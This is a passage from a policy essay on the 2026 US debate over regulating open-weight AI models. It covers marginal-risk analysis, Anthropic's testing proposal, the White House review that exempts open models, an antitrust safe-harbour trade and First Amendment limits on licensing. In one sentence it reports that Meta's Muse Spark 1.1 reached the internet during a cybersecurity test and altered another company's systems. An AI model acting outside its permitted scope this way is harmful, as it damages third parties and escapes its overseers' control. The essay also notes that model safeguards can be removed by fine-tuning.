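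Closed providers could reduce the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing their filters for those teams. Hugging Face might then have got help from a commercial model, though it would still have had to send out sensitive data. A team that hadn't applied before an attack would have to wait for approval while responding to it.

The companies argue more broadly in their letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes this in a company statement. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. In software, a defender can sometimes install a fix within hours of finding a flaw. The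 same access could therefore favour defenders in one field and attackers in another, which is a good reason to set separate thresholds for hacking and biology.

### How the marginal-risk argument has aged

Much of this argument took its present form in 2024, when *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. Under this approach, an analyst identifies a threat, establishes how serious it already is without open models, and examines the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the danger, asks how easily society could defend against the added danger, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

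The researchers found that most existing studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. For example, a study might show that an open model could write a phishing email, but not whether criminals already had enough good ones. The researchers judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The thousands of likeness models on Civitai and Hugging Face support their judgment about fake images.

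The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but did not rule out future ones. The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with indicators of risk, and act if those indicators showed a need.

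The NTIA's caution was reasonable given the models of the time. The evidence on hacking has since changed a great deal. GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, and K3.1 Pro has broken into simulated company networks. Anyone who cites the 2024 conclusion today as a finding that open models are safe is omitting part of what it said.

The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives a current version of the marginal-risk argument for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper argues that an attacker needs practical experience, a laboratory, materials and equipment as well as instructions. It adds that closed models can provide much of the same text, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers.

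OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss partly support the point about practical skill, but gpt-oss is a 2025 model and later models may be better. The comparison with closed models is weaker because it leaves out their providers' filters and user bans.

The argument about foreign models is strong against an American rule that binds only American developers, but it doesn't show that the foreign models are harmless. It is also an argument against the proposed ban, because if attackers abroad can download K3 regardless, stopping a law-abiding company in Ohio from using it removes a customer and leaves the attackers with the same model.

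### Anthropic's alternative to a ban

Amodei made the same point in his statement of 27 July. He wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever his goal.

Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it keeps secret. Amodei also worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may add to this second risk because developers can't monitor the copies or withdraw them.

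He therefore called for tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Amodei spoke favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He said the testing would work only if it were global, so China would need to take part.

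Masnick replied two days later in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), whose headline continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Masnick considers distillation a form of learning from observed results, not theft, and notes that Anthropic trained its own models on other people's books. He also warns that restrictions on open models would lead developers worldwide to build on non-American ones.

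The charge fits the chip and distillation measures better than it fits the testing. Both would make Chinese models weaker at everything, including translation and arithmetic, whether or not a particular model was dangerous. Amodei would accept this, since his main aim is to slow frontier AI development in China. But his policy would also reduce the supply of good, harmless open models, which he calls a public good.

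The two sides also agree on part of the distillation question. The letter defends the practice, which surprised Willison, but its signatories accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models deserve targeted legal and commercial remedies. Amodei wrote that he supports such remedies too. They still have to agree on where ordinary use ends, because training on a thousand of a rival's answers differs only in scale from training on a hundred million.

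Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban depends on what a model must do to pass. Amodei's statement leaves that open.

| Standard for passing | Likely result for open-weight models |
|---|---|
| The released version refuses harmful requests | Many could pass, but users can remove the refusals |
| Nobody can remove the safeguards | Probably none could pass |
| The version an attacker could make stays below a fixed level of danger | Weaker models pass, and the strongest may fail |
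| The version an attacker could make adds little to what is already public | Most models behind the best open one pass |

Masnick would be right if the standard required safeguards that nobody can remove, because publishing a capable model would remain legal but no developer could ever qualify. A fixed limit on danger would stop only the models that exceeded it, and a standard that compared each model with those already public would stop even fewer. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by naming the standard it wants and showing which existing open models would meet it.

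Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that Anthropic wants to target Chinese models while sparing open models generally, and recommends making access to the American market depend on safety tests. A common test would at least treat American and Chinese models with the same abilities alike, but the administration had none.

### The federal review that leaves open models out

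On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies its framework for reviewing models before release. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national-security risks, and developers may give the government such a model up to 30 days before release. Fortune's source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said that the policy would not apply to open-weight models.

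The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American reports, says that open models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply. The government did not plan to publish the framework, so developers have no public threshold for when this would happen.

Exempting open models makes some practical sense while they trail closed ones. If the lag is four to seven months, a review of the best closed model in January gives the government some idea of what open models might do between May and August. But that warning is useful only if somebody acts on it before those open models come out. Review before release also matters most for the models the framework exempts, because nobody can recall copies of them.

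Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argued in Tech Policy Press that the review should cover both open-weight and closed models. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy wrote that it makes no sense for publishing the weights to exempt the new model from testing that its predecessor would need.

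A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safety features of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply understates the difference, because a closed model's host can still shut the altered model down. The better answer is to test the open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

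MacCarthy also accepts that a review with consequences means banning models that fail. He thinks a ban could work because users get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Offshore providers would remain outside it, and he proposes dealing with them through cooperation with China. He thinks China would have a reason to cooperate if every model had to pass the review before entering the American market.

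A ban would be quite effective at keeping dangerous models away from ordinary companies, but those companies are not the main danger. Criminals could still download the models from foreign mirrors or use them on foreign servers, as they could under export controls.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

On 23 October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed getting more open models from American companies instead of keeping Chinese ones out. It noted that American open releases are voluntary and occasional, so developers can't base plans on them. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

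The same laboratories want Congress to reduce the legal risk of cooperating on security, which arises because antitrust law prohibits many agreements between competitors. If three AI companies discover that the same group is distilling their models, sharing technical evidence may be lawful, but agreeing to refuse the same customers could look like an illegal boycott. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security cooperation.

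The companies have also sought a broader exemption that would let them slow AI development together. The administration called this request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An agreement to slow down could reduce danger, but it could also protect the companies from competition, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust liability when they cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. Only laboratories that claimed this protection would have to commit, in return, to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

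The safe harbour covers only antitrust liability. If a criminal used one of the published models in an attack, it would not protect the model's developer from a lawsuit by the victims. The term "safe harbour" may mislead people who expect it to protect open releases from liability in general.

Under this proposal, a model is too dangerous to publish if it fails the independent evaluation. The institute's summary sets no compute or capability threshold, so the proposal's effect would depend mostly on the standard the evaluators use. Three cases show where the proposal would need more detail.

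A university that publishes a 1-billion-parameter translation model has no reason to coordinate with rivals, so it would neither claim the safe harbour nor owe any testing under it, which is an advantage over a general licensing scheme. But a large laboratory could publish a similar model to meet its commitment. That model would pass any sensible evaluation but would not give American developers an alternative to K3. The word "capable" therefore needs a minimum level, and evaluators could keep tests short for models near that minimum, in proportion to the risk.

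For a model near the frontier, the timing of the release matters as much as the evaluation. Suppose the best open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If a laboratory releases the weights of its leading model twelve months after the hosted launch, the model will be about eight months behind the best open model. The release will add little risk, but few people will switch to it from a Chinese model. If the laboratory releases the weights after two months, its model will be about two months ahead of other open models. People will want it, but evaluators will have no comparable open model to support a claim that it adds little risk.

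If a laboratory has to release a model only if it passes evaluation, a laboratory whose models always fail could keep its antitrust protection without publishing anything, and would have little reason to make its models safe enough to release. Congress could instead require a laboratory whose model fails to publish the strongest version that passes, perhaps a smaller model or one trained on filtered data. A laboratory that found no publishable version within a set time would lose the protection.

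Derivative models are the hardest case. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model that passes its independent evaluation, and a start-up then trains it on hacking exercises and posts the result. The start-up never claimed the safe harbour, so it has made no commitment to test anything. The same is true of someone who only removes the model's refusals. The evaluation of the original model is therefore the only check, and it would have to test the model after worst-case retraining and leave a margin for tools developed later.

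The proposal would not directly address dangerous Chinese models, which would stay available, but it could reduce American companies' dependence on them without banning anything. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that users around the world will adopt the best models wherever they come from, so an American release would have to compete on quality. Hedlin similarly wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority.

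### What the First Amendment would require of a licence

If Congress went further and required a licence to publish weights, developers could challenge the requirement under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government power to stop speech before it happens. An official in charge of licensing could block publication by refusing a licence or never answering the application.

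The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the board had to go to court and prove its case, and that court had to rule promptly. The state could still license films, but these safeguards kept a censor's delay or mistake from becoming a permanent ban.

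Encryption software is the closest precedent for model weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program's source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, finding that the rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The court set that decision aside when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. The panel's reasoning is still influential, but it is not binding.

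Weights may receive less protection than source code. Programmers write and read code to exchange ideas, but nobody writes the numbers in a model one by one or reads them as text. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because the order targeted what the program did. The government could defend a licence for weights in the same way, as a rule about a hacking tool rather than an opinion. Developers would reply that researchers share weights to communicate and test scientific results. No court appears to have settled the question.

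Procedural limits would be wise even if weights turned out to have weak protection. The Supreme Court has held that even permit systems unrelated to the content of speech need adequate standards and must allow courts to review the decisions. The federal framework would fare badly if Congress made it mandatory as it stands, because its main terms apparently lack clear definitions and its criteria are secret, so a developer couldn't show a judge that an official had misapplied them.

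A workable licence might apply only above a published threshold and give the government 30 days to test a model. To block publication after that, the government would have to present its evidence to a judge, in private if the details would help attackers. This would protect developers of satirical or politically unwelcome models, because an official's dislike of a model would not be a ground for refusal.

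The drawback is that a deadline can expire before the testers have finished. A later order can stop showings of a film that was wrongly permitted, but by the time a model is banned, copies of its weights will already exist. A court should therefore be able to extend the deadline briefly if the government shows specific evidence of severe danger, but not merely because its testing team is short of staff.

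A ban on using Chinese models would raise a different question, since a Chinese company abroad has no First Amendment rights but American users do. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political literature by post. The government would probably cite the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the court upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating it in the United States. That decision relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, a concern that applies fairly well to Moonshot's hosted service but hardly to a copy of K3 running on an American company's disconnected server.

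### American policy in early December 2026

The government does not appear to have banned American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. After the industry protested, officials turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder, though sanctions and blacklisting remained possible. The voluntary review still seemed to exclude open models. The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security also omitted open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*), but the White House science office was then still due to produce a separate AI plan.

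Companies were still lobbying against restrictions on 2 December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group argued that many industries benefit from the models, partly through lower costs. American developers could still publish a model of any ability without federal permission, and could choose for themselves which tests to run before release.
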